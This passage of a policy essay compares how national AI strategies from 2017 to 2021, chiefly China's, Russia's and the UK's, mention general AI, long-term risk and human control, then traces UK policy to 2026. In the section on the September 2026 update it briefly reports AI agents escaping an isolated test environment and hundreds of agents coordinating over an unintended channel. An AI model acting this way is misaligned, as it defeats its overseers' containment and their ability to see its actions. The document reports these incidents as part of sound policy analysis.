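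The plan's most ambitious aim does not mention general AI by name, so a search for the term would miss it. In the section on basic theory, the State Council calls for "hybrid enhanced intelligence" whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", as translated by Creemers and colleagues. This is close to a description of superintelligence, except that the system is hybrid, combining people and machines. The accompanying box specifies research on "human in the loop" designs, in which a person takes part while the system works. People would therefore be part of the system even if it surpassed human intelligence, though the drafters present this as a way to build a better system and do not mention safety.

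### The dangers in the Chinese plan

Near the start of the plan, the State Council says AI would help China compete internationally, drive growth and improve public services, but its uncertain development would also create "new challenges". The State Council calls AI a "disruptive technology" because it affects so many areas at once, and warns that it could change the structure of employment, damage law and social ethics, violate privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. It also expects AI to have far-reaching effects on government, economic security, social stability and global governance.

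All four problems could come from machines that work as intended. A reliable factory robot can still put people out of work, and a face-recognition system invades privacy more effectively when it is accurate. The State Council also wants disruption. A few pages later, it calls on researchers to achieve "disruptive" breakthroughs, using the same Chinese word, 颠覆性.

The plan is unusually clear about what officials meant by long-term risk. In the chapter on supervision, the State Council tells regulators to focus on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. A survey that counted any reference to long-term dangers would include this passage, although it has no evident connection with machines more capable than people.

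China's State Council promises to take part in the global governance of AI and to strengthen research on shared international problems such as 机器人异化, which Creemers and colleagues translate as "robot alienation". 异化 is the Chinese term for alienation in Marx's sense, in which the things people make come to stand over them as an alien power. Applied to robots, it could mean that machines turn against their makers' purposes, or that people become estranged from their work and from each other as robots take over. The State Council does not explain the phrase but pairs it with safety supervision, which slightly favours the first reading. If that reading is right, the plan commits China to studying something like loss of control, in a phrase that a search for English terms would probably miss.

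### Two meanings of control

A demand for control can mean that people should be able to understand what a machine is doing, overrule it and switch it off, or that the state should decide who may build, sell or use a technology, and on what terms. A government can have either kind of control without the other. A foreign program may fully obey its user while running on servers that the government cannot inspect, and a ministry may own a system whose decisions it cannot explain or reverse.

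One way to sort the passages is to ask whether a machine that always did what its operator wanted would meet their demands. It would be enough for human control over machines, but not for state control, because the operator could be a criminal, a foreign company or a critic of the government.

Most of the relevant wording in the Russian decree concerns the state. CSET's summary of the strategy lists technological sovereignty among the principles meant to guide development. Paragraph 19 describes this as the necessary level of self-sufficiency, achieved partly through the predominant use of Russian AI. One reason, given in paragraph 16, is that a few leading firms are trying to secure their dominance of the world market. Under paragraph 39, data should be stored mainly inside Russia, and Russian public authorities and organisations should have priority access to it. A foreign system would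 not meet these aims even if it were perfectly obedient. The Russian noun for control, контроль, appears in paragraph 38, but there it means checking that people describe and label data by a common method.

Two Russian passages concern people's control over machines. One of them, paragraph 8, notes that neural networks, the systems behind most modern AI, are extremely hard to interpret, so people may doubt their results and, in the Russian text, cancel them. The translation says "rejected by the user", which loses the sense of overruling a decision. The drafters raise the point because mistrust could hold back AI development. They call for AI whose workings people can understand, which would make oversight easier, but their stated reason is to increase trust.

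Paragraph 49 is firmer. It calls for a legal procedure to let AI systems take certain decisions, including in the work of public authorities, with two exceptions. People would keep any decision that might infringe someone's rights or legitimate interests, and any public function that ensures the safety of the population and the state. This is control in the ordinary sense, a limit on what officials may hand over to a machine, and it would apply to a simple program as much as to a general AI. The main purpose of the paragraph is to allow more automated decisions than before.

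The Chinese plan is harder to classify because it uses 控制, the ordinary word for control, in two senses. It is mostly an engineering term, as in the steering of drones and vehicles. In the chapter on public security, it refers to control by the state over people and events, with AI as the means. That chapter calls for a system for "monitoring, early warning and control", with police equipment that combines video analysis and biometric identification.

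The word 可控, "controllable", occurs three times, always together with 安全, which means both "safe" and "secure". Creemers and colleagues translate 安全 as "safe" once, in "safe, reliable, and controllable", and as "secure" twice, in "secure and controllable". English readers may therefore think of machines that malfunction in the first case and of hackers or foreign suppliers in the other two.

After listing four problems, the State Council says it wants to ensure "the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". In the chapter on supervision, it wants to regulate that development so that it stays within a safe and controllable range. Grammatically, both passages are about the State Council controlling the development of AI. In the third passage, it asks for secure and controllable applications, which could equally refer to control over the machines themselves or over who supplies and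 operates them.

Even so, some of the proposed supervision would help people control machines. The State Council plans to oversee algorithms from design to use, hold designers accountable, and test systems for risk, uncertainty and explainability. It also wants ready solutions for emergencies in complex AI scenarios, and some capacity to assess and control AI security by 2025. A regulator with these powers could identify a system that its operators did not understand. The state would supervise developers partly to find out how their machines behave.

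The clearest example of state control comes just before the Chinese plan's list of dangers. The State Council writes that AI can detect changes in how groups think and feel, and that it has an "irreplaceable role" in maintaining social stability. The next paragraph includes social stability among the things AI will affect. AI is therefore both a tool for maintaining public order and a possible threat to it. Both are reasons to demand "controllable" AI, even without the prospect of a machine escaping its makers. The plan ends with a section on guiding public opinion, in which the State Council wants the media to make the healthy development of AI a consensus throughout society. This gave the State Council a reason to present the dangers as manageable.

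Some of the wording on control in both documents would thus support people's control over machines, but none of it mentions general AI. The Russian remark on overruling neural networks and the Chinese phrase about robot alienation come closest to describing loss of control, though neither uses the word "control".

### The language of 2025

In a 2025 commentary for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that China was not racing towards general AI. They wrote that its top leaders had not made general AI a national priority or target, and that most influential policy advisers doubted it was imminent. They were making a case for cooperation with China and against an American account of an arms race, but their description fits China's 2017 plan, which gave general AI one line among dozens of research topics. China's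 official language about control has changed little since then. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan on AI governance that called for "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness", which adds fairness to the 2017 formula. Russia's official language has become more explicit about general AI, as a 2024 amendment added a definition of strong AI to its strategy to 2030.

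## The British strategy of 2021 and its sentence on non-aligned general AI

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, published on 22 September 2021, says that the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", which would bring "unforeseeable changes" to Britain and the rest of the world. This was more specific than the Russian government's 2019 warning that general AI might have negative consequences, which gave no examples.

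The sentence opens a short passage headed "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", near the end of the chapter on governing AI. It is a risk mention, and the risk is that people might build a general AI whose goals differ from theirs. The culture secretary presented the strategy to Parliament as a command paper, the usual form for major statements of government policy, so the sentence is the government's own position, whereas the Estonian remarks on strong AI came from advisers.

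### The wording of the sentence

"Non-aligned" comes from research on AI safety, and the strategy does not define it. The term refers to a danger that comes from the system itself. The strategy treats misuse separately, and its next paragraph calls for protecting the country from "bad actors using AI" and also from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". None of the German, Indian, Estonian, Norwegian, Russian or Chinese passages separates these two dangers so clearly.

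An earlier discussion of general AI in the strategy, headed "The longer term", gives some idea of what alignment meant in the document. It mentions concern about "non-human-aligned systems" and the aim of steering AI in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction", but doesn't specify which humans. A system that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned with one person, and only the word "peaceful" helps to exclude it.

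"Long term" could describe a risk far in the future or one whose effects would last. The first reading is more likely, because the next paragraph turns to concerns that need attention "here and now", such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure. The government gives no date or probability. "The longer term" suggests a reason. Since the 1950s, AI researchers' promises have always remained "about 20 years away", and enthusiasm has repeatedly given way to "AI winters", when interest in the field collapsed. India and Norway had called general AI a long way off, but the British strategy declined to predict when it would arrive and called it "critical" to take the possibility seriously anyway. This is the more defensible position, since a record of failed forecasts is a reason to distrust any confident date, including a distant one.

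"Unforeseeable changes" is milder than it sounds, because the changes could be good, such as cures for most diseases. The phrase also fits awkwardly with the strategy's promise two paragraphs later to "accurately assess" long-term risks. Even if nobody can foresee how society would change, officials can measure what current systems do and check whether the civil service employs people who understand them, but that is a smaller task than the promise implies.

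The strategy says that the government takes the risk of non-aligned general AI "seriously". That word describes an attitude, so nobody could show that the government had broken a commitment by it. Readers have to judge the sentence by the commitments that follow it.

The passage does not mention extinction or catastrophe, but the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) uses stronger language elsewhere. In "The longer term", the government accepts a responsibility to look at the "extreme risks that could be made real with AGI". The last action in the governance chapter is to work with national security, defence and leading researchers to learn how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". In the web version, the endnote on non-human-aligned systems cites a 2016 Technology Review article whose title includes the phrase "existential risk". The next note cites *Human Compatible*,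 a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping advanced AI under human control.

The drafters therefore knew the argument that misaligned AI could lead to human extinction, and cited two of its best-known statements, but they put a softer version in the text. They probably did so because a sentence about extinction would have been hard to fit into the rest of the document. Its first heading promises to make Britain a "global AI superpower", and Dorries's foreword promises the most pro-innovation regulation in the world.

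One phrase in "The longer term" is less well informed. The section says that AI could change the world "long before any system 'wakes up'", which brings in consciousness, the same irrelevant distinction that weakened the Indian paper's argument. The quotation marks around "wakes up" may mean that the phrase is only a borrowed popular image.

### How much of the strategy it fills

The passage is 314 words long and takes up the sixtieth page of a 65-page document. Its sentence on non-aligned general AI is 27 words long, and most of the rest concerns more immediate dangers and the duties of particular departments. Another passage, "The longer term", on pages 17 and 18, adds about 310 words, roughly half of them about general AI. Even counting both passages in full, the strategy gives general AI and long-term risk little more than 600 words.

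In the printed version, the summary of key actions lists 39 actions, two of which concern long-term safety. The forewords by the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, and the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, do not mention the subject.

General AI takes up only a small share of the strategy, but it appears in the context chapter, the governance chapter and the list of actions. This makes it unlikely that the material was copied, as the Indian definitions probably were. The strategy gives a reason for taking general AI seriously, cites sources for it and assigns work to a named office, so its drafters must have considered the question.

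The government also ranked general AI second to systems that already existed, whose economic and social outcomes were its "first focus". This is almost a scoping mention, but it does not exclude general AI.

### What the government promised to do

Three commitments in the passage bear directly on general AI. The Office for AI, the unit in charge of AI policy across government, would coordinate the assessment of "long term AI safety and risks", including the government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure. The government also called it critical to monitor progress in AI in a "more precise and timely" way, and promised to "work to do so". Central government would work with the national security services to consider "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue".

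The third promise is looser than it looks, because considering something as a security issue is less than treating it as one, and the government set no date for a decision. The phrase "more general AI" was useful, though, because it covers systems between a single-purpose program and full AGI, including the chatbots of the next few years. If the promise had been limited to AGI, officials could have put off considering those systems.

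The list of key actions adds a "horizon scanning" function, the civil service term for a systematic search for future problems, to make the government more aware of AI safety. The timeframe is six months in the printed version and six to twelve months in the web version. No other long-term commitment has even an approximate deadline, and the passage attaches no money to any of these commitments.

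The passage also contains two promises less related to general AI. The Ministry of Defence would set out how it develops and uses AI, and ministers would use the National Security and Investment Act against "a small number of potentially concerning actors". That act lets the government intervene when a takeover could harm national security.

### How readers reacted

People who already worried about extinction from AI noticed the passage immediately. In an online discussion among effective altruists, many of whom consider advanced AI one of the world's most important problems, one commenter said it was great that the government had put general AI safety and catastrophic risks on its agenda. Another was impressed by the expert advice the drafters had evidently received.

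A writer on a related forum was also pleased, but objected that governments had so far treated the control of advanced AI mainly as a matter of national security. This made no sense to him, since a machine that escaped control would threaten every country. He saw the British sentence as an improvement because it refers to "the UK and the world", and thought this was the first time a government had expressed the concern in global terms. Someone replied that the older framing was practical, because governments have large budgets for national security and anyone who wants a share of that money has to show that extinction threatens national security.

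Both had a point. The strategy's sentence on non-aligned general AI mentions the world, but its actions hardly extend beyond Britain. Horizon scanning and coordination by the Office for AI are domestic tasks, and the third main commitment falls to the national security services. The strategy's section on international governance covers human rights, technical standards and the abuse of AI by authoritarian states, but does not mention general AI. The reply was a good guess at how officials might win support for the subject inside government, though nothing in the strategy confirms this reasoning.

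A review for clients by the law firm CMS, *National AI Strategy*, listed regulation, infrastructure, skills and diversity as the key challenges the government had identified. General AI was not on the list. The review also said the British strategy differed from those of other countries in its plans for computing infrastructure and its focus on international technical standards. For anyone comparing strategies by their attitude to general AI, the passage on page 60 is the British strategy's most distinctive feature. CMS's omission of it is understandable, because the passage places no duty on companies and gave clients nothing to act on.

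CMS criticised the strategy because most of its promises had no date and it was unclear how much money would go to its goals. This criticism applies especially to the long-term commitments.

### The progress report of 2022

Ten months later, on 18 July 2022, the UK Government published its *National AI Strategy - AI Action Plan* (2022), which ministers presented as an overview of progress on the strategy. The plan does not mention general AI, long-term safety, horizon scanning or catastrophic risk.

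| Commitment in September 2021 | What the government reported in July 2022 |
|---|---|
| Office for AI to coordinate an assessment of long-term safety and risks | Nothing |
| More precise and timely monitoring of progress in AI | Nothing on what systems can do; new data on the size of the AI sector and its use by firms |
| Horizon scanning on AI safety | Nothing |
| Narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue | No mention of the issue; a Defence AI Strategy and ethical rules for AI at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
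| Learning to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks | Nothing |
| Ministry of Defence to explain its approach to AI | Done, in a strategy and a policy statement |
| Using the National Security and Investment Act | Act in operation |

The commitments to publish a document or pass a law were complete, but the report left out those that called for officials to study a future danger. Officials may still have started on them. The government described the plan as a showcase of its activity, and work with the security services would probably have stayed confidential. Under the web version's timetable, officials also had another two months to set up horizon scanning. But Parliament and the public had no way to check, and the report, which included updates on satellite maps of English crops, contained nothing about the risk that ministers had taken seriously in September.

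The priorities for the next 12 months have the same emphasis. On governance, the government planned to work on a white paper and technical standards. It also wanted more investment in computing capacity, fellowships and the understanding of "fundamental AI". This last item is the closest the plan comes to the safety research that the 2021 strategy expected from a national programme on AI theory.

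### From the white paper to the AI Security Institute

The 2021 strategy promised a white paper, a document in which the government sets out planned policy, for early 2022. The action plan promised it for the end of that year, and it came out in March 2023. The paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, left existing regulators in charge and gave them five common principles, the first of which was safety, security and robustness. It also proposed a central function to coordinate and monitor the system. In the foreword, ministers named physical harm and damage to national security among the possible risks of AI. The central function resembled the coordinating role that the 2021 strategy had given the Office for AI, though its main job was to monitor the new framework.

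The government went further in its response to the consultation on *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, where it sorted the main concerns into "societal harms, misuse risks, and autonomy risks". The last two roughly repeat the 2021 strategy's distinction between bad actors and unsafe technology. By then the government had also set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which grew out of the Bletchley Park summit of 2023. The summit also produced the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks.

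The institute does much of what the government promised in the 2021 passage. It was set up to study what the most advanced systems can do and what risks they pose, and to work with developers on alignment before release. It employs over a hundred technical experts, which answers the earlier question about expertise in government. Its tests also provide the precise monitoring that the strategy described as critical.

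There is little evidence that the sentence of 2021 led directly to the institute of 2023. The progress report published between them does not mention the subject, and ChatGPT changed the politics of AI in the meantime. The 2021 strategy may still have helped, since officials who wanted such a body could refer to an existing government position on general AI. It is much harder to identify what the government delivered under its own commitments before ChatGPT.

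After the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the next government's programme, ministers promised legislation in a written statement to the UK Parliament. The law would place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models and give the institute a permanent legal basis, with a remit to make AI safer "over the longer term".

The government's focus then returned to economic opportunity. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, commissioned the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which appeared in January 2025. In his foreword, he treated safety as an area where Britain had already shown leadership. A year later, the government reported on a progress page, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), that it had met its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 actions. The long-term commitments of 2021 never had a similar public tally.

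Kyle, the minister who commissioned the plan for growth, also held a version of the 2021 concern. In September 2025, an MP reminded his successor, Liz Kendall, that Kyle had warned about losing control of general AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Topical Questions*, a record of exchanges in the House of Commons.

### The AI update of September 2026 and after

In May 2026 an MP asked the government how it was making sure that companies develop AI responsibly. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, named the AI Security Institute, a growing industry of firms that check AI systems, and regulation "at the point of use". Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the follow-up question cited warnings of existential risks on a par with nuclear or biological threats. Regulation at the point of use is a weak answer to that concern because it begins only once a system is in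 use, and a non-aligned system could cause harm while its developer is still testing it.

On 7 September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about actual cases of the problem that summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. One escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days over a channel that nobody had meant them to have.

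Narayan also played the incidents down somewhat. All of them happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and he thought existing security practice would almost certainly have prevented them. But he warned of a significant risk to public safety and national security if AI advanced faster than the techniques to "secure, control, or reliably direct" it.

Each of the three main commitments of 2021 has some counterpart in his statement:

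- The institute assesses safety and risk, in place of the Office for AI's coordinating role.
- Its testing, which Narayan cited, found that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.
- Security ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre now work on autonomous AI, and the government has committed £115 million from its defence investment plan to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents.

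The law on the most powerful models is missing. Narayan mentioned a bill to protect critical services from cyberattacks, but no bill to regulate AI developers.

His statement also never mentions general AI or superintelligence. Under the categories used for the strategies of 2017 to 2022, it would count only as control wording, while the single sentence of 2021 counts as a risk mention. Counting terms would therefore wrongly rank the sentence above the update, even though the update describes actual failures of control and has a budget, and the sentence had neither.

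Stan (2026) reported on 15 September, in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and that the government had replied that this was not the right approach. A week later, in a letter to a parliamentary committee, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

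By October the vocabulary had changed. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and promised machines that leave human beings in charge. He planned to amend the cyber bill to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told ITPro in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. The passage in the 2021 strategy largely lacked these too.

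On 30 November Prime Minister Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute stressed its uncertainty but wrote that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 10 Downing Street news release about his remarks, the government announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. The announcement came five years after the 2021 strategy promised to consider AI as a top-level issue.

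## How many strategies mention general AI, long-term risk or loss of control

At least eight of 12 countries named or described general AI in a national strategy published between 2017 and 2021. Two of the eight, Russia and the United Kingdom, presented it as a source of danger. None of the 12 explicitly mentioned people losing control of an AI system.

These figures come from 14 documents. Eight are the strategies of Canada, China, Germany, India, Estonia, Norway, Russia and the United Kingdom. Another is the report that Estonia's experts wrote before the cabinet adopted its own text, and the other five come from Finland, Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands. Eight of 12 is a large share, but the count omits 56 other countries that had a strategy by the end of 2022, including Czechia, Malta, Singapore, Japan, Spain, Poland, Australia, Brazil, Chile, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates.

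### Two reports from Finland

In May 2017 Finland's minister of economic affairs appointed a steering group of company executives, researchers and officials to plan an AI programme. Its first report came out in Finnish on 23 October. An English version followed in December as *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Finnish Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, 2017). The count covers the opening pages and appendices of the English version.

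One appendix, "What is artificial intelligence?", describes AI by how well a system learns, how wide a range of tasks it can do, and how autonomous it is. To illustrate range, the group points out that a program may translate better than people do and still be useless at driving a car, while one person can do both. It defines general AI as a human-like system for a wide range of tasks and adds that "we are still a long way off from this scenario". Almost the same words appear later in the Indian and Norwegian papers. Like the Indian paper, the Finnish report calls general AI distant without formally excluding it.

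The Finnish group uses the term "general artificial intelligence", so a search for "AGI", "general AI" or "artificial general intelligence" finds nothing in this passage.

The third characteristic, autonomy, has more to do with loss of control than the second. The group defined it partly as how far a system can identify for itself which problem to solve. A system that chooses its own problems could act against its users' wishes even if it worked in only one field, whereas a very versatile system might do only what people asked. The group did not link autonomy to loss of control, and it noted that people still set the problem for present-day systems by choosing the material they learn from.

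The appendix ends with a warning about hype. The group wrote that "we should be critical of the more fantastical future visions and threat scenarios", because these too were a long way off. It mentioned the dangers to discourage people from worrying about them, which is the reverse of a risk mention. It did not specify the scenarios, but they probably did not include mass unemployment, since the preface calls the effect of AI on work and society the most significant open question.

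A search for "threat" would also find the report's abstract, which calls human drivers the "greatest threat to safety". Another match comes from an online consultation that drew 46 answers, in which one respondent saw a threat of large-scale unemployment and another thought the greatest risk was letting companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft get hold of vital national data.

*Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence* (2019), the steering group's final report from the Finnish Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, contains the only forecast with dates in the 14 documents. One chapter summarises interviews that three Finnish researchers held with nine experts, including people from DeepMind, IBM and Siemens. According to this chapter, in 20 to 50 years (2039 to 2069, counting from 2019) AI may match human performance or "even exceed our capabilities in most tasks".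 This describes general AI, and possibly superintelligence, although the chapter uses neither term.

The consequences described in the summary are economic. If machines could do most tasks, companies would need far fewer workers, income from paid work would shrink, and the state would have to find new sources of tax revenue. The chapter also raises the questions of whether AI should only assist people and which tasks it should do independently, but leaves both for public discussion.

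The chapter presents all this as the experts' opinion, so these views have the same standing as the remarks on strong AI by Estonia's advisers. In its own chapter on security, the steering group divides the risks into malicious use of AI, malicious interference with AI systems, and fallible AI. A machine that escaped control might count as fallible AI, but the group's examples are attempts to influence voters, software that attackers tricked into misreading traffic signs, and biased data. The count covers pages 1 to 37 and 94 to 114 of the 133-page English version, so it omits the ends of the experts' chapter and the security chapter.

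### Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands

Sweden is the clearest case of a strategy without any of these passages. The Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation's *National approach to artificial intelligence* (2018) is a 12-page brochure, and the count covers the whole English text. It does not mention general AI under any name, human-level machines, superintelligence or existential risk, and the word "control" does not appear.

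Several phrases in the Swedish strategy look like references to general AI or long-term risk but mean something else. Sweden "needs a strong AI component in non-technical programmes", meaning university courses, and "long-term" describes the supply of expertise. The ministry also expects "unintended or unforeseen consequences", which resembles the "unforeseeable changes" in the British strategy, but it attributes them to biased or manipulated data, lack of transparency, and misuse. A machine search can also miss terms, because the brochure's narrow columns break words at the end of a line. "Artificial" sometimes appears as "artifici-" and "al", and a search for the complete word skips those places. Reading a document this short from start to finish is quicker and safer than searching it.

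The Danish government's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) never uses the terms "general AI" or "strong AI". The count covers its first 30 pages in English, which contain the definitions, the objectives and the ethical principles. On pages 5 and 6 the government distinguishes three stages of AI:

- Today's systems mostly do simple tasks in one limited area, usually faster and more precisely than people.
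- In the "slightly longer term", a system will probably learn tasks in different areas, like a housekeeping robot that works out how to vacuum and tidy without separate programming for each job.
- In the long term, AI that resembles human intelligence could come, though it is "impossible to say for certain when – or whether at all".

The Danish government then said that its strategy starts from the current level of development. This is effectively a scoping mention, and it is better argued than Germany's because it gives uncertainty as the reason, while Germany's gives no reason for leaving out strong AI. The Danish government also admitted that later technology would require initiatives it could not yet predict, and it promised to evaluate the strategy every year. It did not say what development would make it reconsider general AI.

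The middle stage is harder to classify. The government wanted to strengthen Danish research so that it could influence this "broader form" of AI, which looks like a goal mention. The table below does not count the passage as one, because a robot that can do all the housework is still far from doing most of the intellectual work a person can do. The government was otherwise optimistic about the distant future. It noted that some current research might take 50 years to show its significance, and saw a chance to shape AI according to Danish values.

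The Dutch government published its *Strategic Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence* in October 2019, according to AI Watch, the European Commission's service for monitoring AI. The plan uses the Commission's definition of AI, which covers systems that analyse their environment and act "with some degree of autonomy" to achieve specific goals, and does not separate narrow from general AI. The count covers only the first 16 pages of the English version. A mention of general AI or loss of control would most likely appear in the chapters on trust and public safety, which come after page 40, so the count can't establish whether the plan mentions either.

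### The table

A "yes" in the table marks a clear passage of that kind. "Loose" marks a passage that names general AI and calls it distant without excluding it. Norway's is the loosest, since the ministry's definition of AI includes strong AI. A dash means that the count includes no passage of that kind. The count covers the whole text only for Canada, Sweden and the strategy that Estonia's cabinet adopted, so a dash elsewhere doesn't prove that a government never mentioned general AI.

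| Document | Year | Language | Scoping mention | Goal mention | Risk mention | Control wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, budget passage | 2017 | English | – | – | – | – |
| China | 2017 | Chinese | – | Yes, one research topic | – | Yes |
| Finland, first report | 2017 | English | Loose | – | – | – |
| Germany | 2018 | English | Yes | – | – | – |
| India, discussion paper | 2018 | English | Loose | – | – | – |
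| Sweden | 2018 | English | – | – | – | – |
| Denmark | 2019 | English | Yes, without the term | – | – | Yes |
| Estonia, expert report | 2019 | English | Yes | – | – | – |
| Estonia, adopted strategy | 2019 | English | – | – | – | – |
| Finland, final report | 2019 | English | – | – | Interviewed experts only | – |
| Netherlands | 2019 | English | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Russia | 2019 | Russian | – | Yes | Yes, weak | Yes |
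| Norway | 2020 | English | Loose | – | – | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 2021 | English | – | – | Yes | – |
| France, Villani's report | 2018 | Not counted | | | | |
| United States, executive order | 2019 | Not counted | | | | |

The last two rows follow AiLab's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, an online list that treats Villani's report as the French strategy and President Trump's executive order of February 2019 as the American one. Both choices are disputable. Villani's report is advice to the government, and the federal research plans of 2016 and 2019, which are longer and more detailed than the order, could also count as the American strategy. The totals exclude both countries.

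Lists differ in which strategies they count as released. AiLab gives a total of 21 but lists 22, and it classes India, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom as "planned". Using its definition would remove these four from the 12 countries in the table, although AiLab links to the same Swedish, Dutch and Indian documents.

At least 10 of the 14 documents mention general AI. That total counts Finland twice and includes an Estonian mention that the cabinet never adopted, so a count by country is more useful. Counting only each country's official position, and Finland's two reports as one strategy, at least eight of the 12 countries mention general AI. Five have scoping mentions, two of them clear and three loose. China and Russia have goal mentions, and Russia and the United Kingdom have risk mentions. These figures add up to nine because Russia has both a goal mention and a risk mention.

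The total of eight depends on a few decisions that another researcher could reasonably make differently:

- If a passage has to use a recognised name for general AI, Denmark drops out and the total is seven of 12.
- If only texts that a government issued as its own strategy count, India's discussion paper and the Finnish steering group's reports drop out, which leaves six of ten.
- If expert reports count as much as adopted strategies, Estonia joins and the total is nine of 12.

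The share of countries in the table ranges from 58 to 75 per cent across these versions, so it is a majority in each.

Decisions about what to count matter more for the risk mentions because there are so few. The Finnish experts' forecast could be counted as a third, since in it long-term AI causes trouble for workers and the tax system. The total excludes it because the steering group reported it as other people's opinion, and because the trouble would come from machines that did exactly what their owners wanted.

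### What "long term" refers to

The phrase "long term" appears in several of these documents, with a different meaning in nearly every one. In China's plan it concerns social ethics, and in Sweden's brochure it concerns the supply of skilled people. The Dutch government hoped to profit from AI in the long term. Denmark's government used the phrase for the arrival of human-like AI, without connecting it to any danger. The Finnish experts used it for the decades in which paid work might become less common.

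Only the British government wrote about a long-term risk that comes from the AI system itself. A keyword search for "long term" would match six documents, making long-term risk seem a more common subject than it was.

### How the total changes by year

The next table gives each country the year of its first document in the count.

| Year | Countries in the count | With a mention of general AI |
|---|---|---|
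| 2017 | 3 (Canada, China, Finland) | 2 |
| 2018 | 3 (Germany, India, Sweden) | 2 |
| 2019 | 4 (Denmark, Estonia, Netherlands, Russia) | At least 2 |
| 2020 | 1 (Norway) | 1 |
| 2021 | 1 (United Kingdom) | 1 |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 |

Only 2017 can be called complete. Faveri and Bhasin list these three countries for that year, so by their definition two of the first three strategies mentioned general AI. The OECD's list for 2017 has Japan in place of China. On that list, one of the three strategies mentioned general AI, or two if Japan's did.

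The later rows cover too few countries to show a trend. The share goes from two-thirds in 2018 to at least half in 2019 and then to 100 per cent, but the last figure comes from one country in each of two years. The count includes four countries for 2019, the busiest year, while Faveri and Bhasin had 18 strategies from that year in English. Their totals also imply that 19 countries published their first strategy in 2021 or 2022, but the count includes only the British text from those two years.

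The kinds of mention change a little over time. In 2017 and 2018, governments either set general AI aside or, in China's case, listed it as a research topic, while both mentions of risk date from 2019 or later. This could reflect growing concern, but it could equally be chance, since changing the date of a single document would remove the pattern.

### How far the total can stand for 68 countries

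A count of some strategies sets limits on the share of all strategies that contain a mention. Suppose N countries have a strategy, m of those strategies have been checked, and a of the checked strategies contain a mention. The share among all N is at least a/N, if none of the unchecked strategies contains a mention, and at most (a + N − m)/N, if all of them do.

Suppose a researcher checks 30 of the 68 strategies and finds a mention in eight. The share of all 68 with a mention could be as low as 8/68, or 12 per cent, if none of the other 38 had one, and as high as 46/68, or 68 per cent, if they all did. The researcher could truthfully report a mention in eight of the 30 strategies checked, or 27 per cent, and still not know whether most of the 68 had one.

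The real count has the same number of mentions but far fewer documents. The formula also works only if each checked document recorded as having no mention really has none, so the Dutch plan has to be counted as unchecked. That leaves 11 checked countries, eight with a mention and three without, and the true share for all 68 lies between 12 and 96 per cent. For risk mentions the lower limit is 3 per cent, and the upper limit would be 85 per cent even if every dash in that column and the Dutch row were confirmed to mean no mention.

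The distance between the limits is (N − m)/N, the share of strategies that nobody has checked. It does not depend on how many mentions turn up, so narrowing it requires checking more documents, not interpreting the 12 countries more carefully. A researcher would have to check 62 of the 68 strategies to get the limits within ten percentage points of each other. Establishing whether most countries mentioned general AI would take 35 strategies with a mention or 34 without one. So far there are eight with a mention and three without.

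Uncertainty about N matters much less. Using the AI Index total of 62 instead of 68 changes the range to between 13 and 95 per cent. Choosing an earlier date does not narrow the range much either. In June 2019 the WRR's *Internationaal AI-beleid* (2019), a paper from the Dutch government's scientific advisory council, reported that at least 25 countries had published or announced a strategy since 2017. Seven countries in the count had published by then, and five of their strategies contained a mention. If the total was 25, the share of strategies with a mention was between 20 and 92 per cent.

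### Why these 12 countries are not typical

The 12 countries are not a random sample, so ordinary sampling statistics cannot narrow the range. The way they came into the count probably makes mentions look more common than they were. In a random sample, eight of 12 would suggest a share of roughly 40 to 86 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

Seven of the 12 countries (Germany, India, Estonia, Norway, Russia, China and the United Kingdom) were included because of what their drafters wrote about general AI or control, and six of them have a mention. Canada was included because it was the first country with a strategy, and Finland, Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands came from a general list of countries to check. Two of these five have a mention, and of the five only Finland used a name for general AI. Five countries are too few for an estimate, but two of five is a better first guess for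 the countries not counted here than eight of 12.

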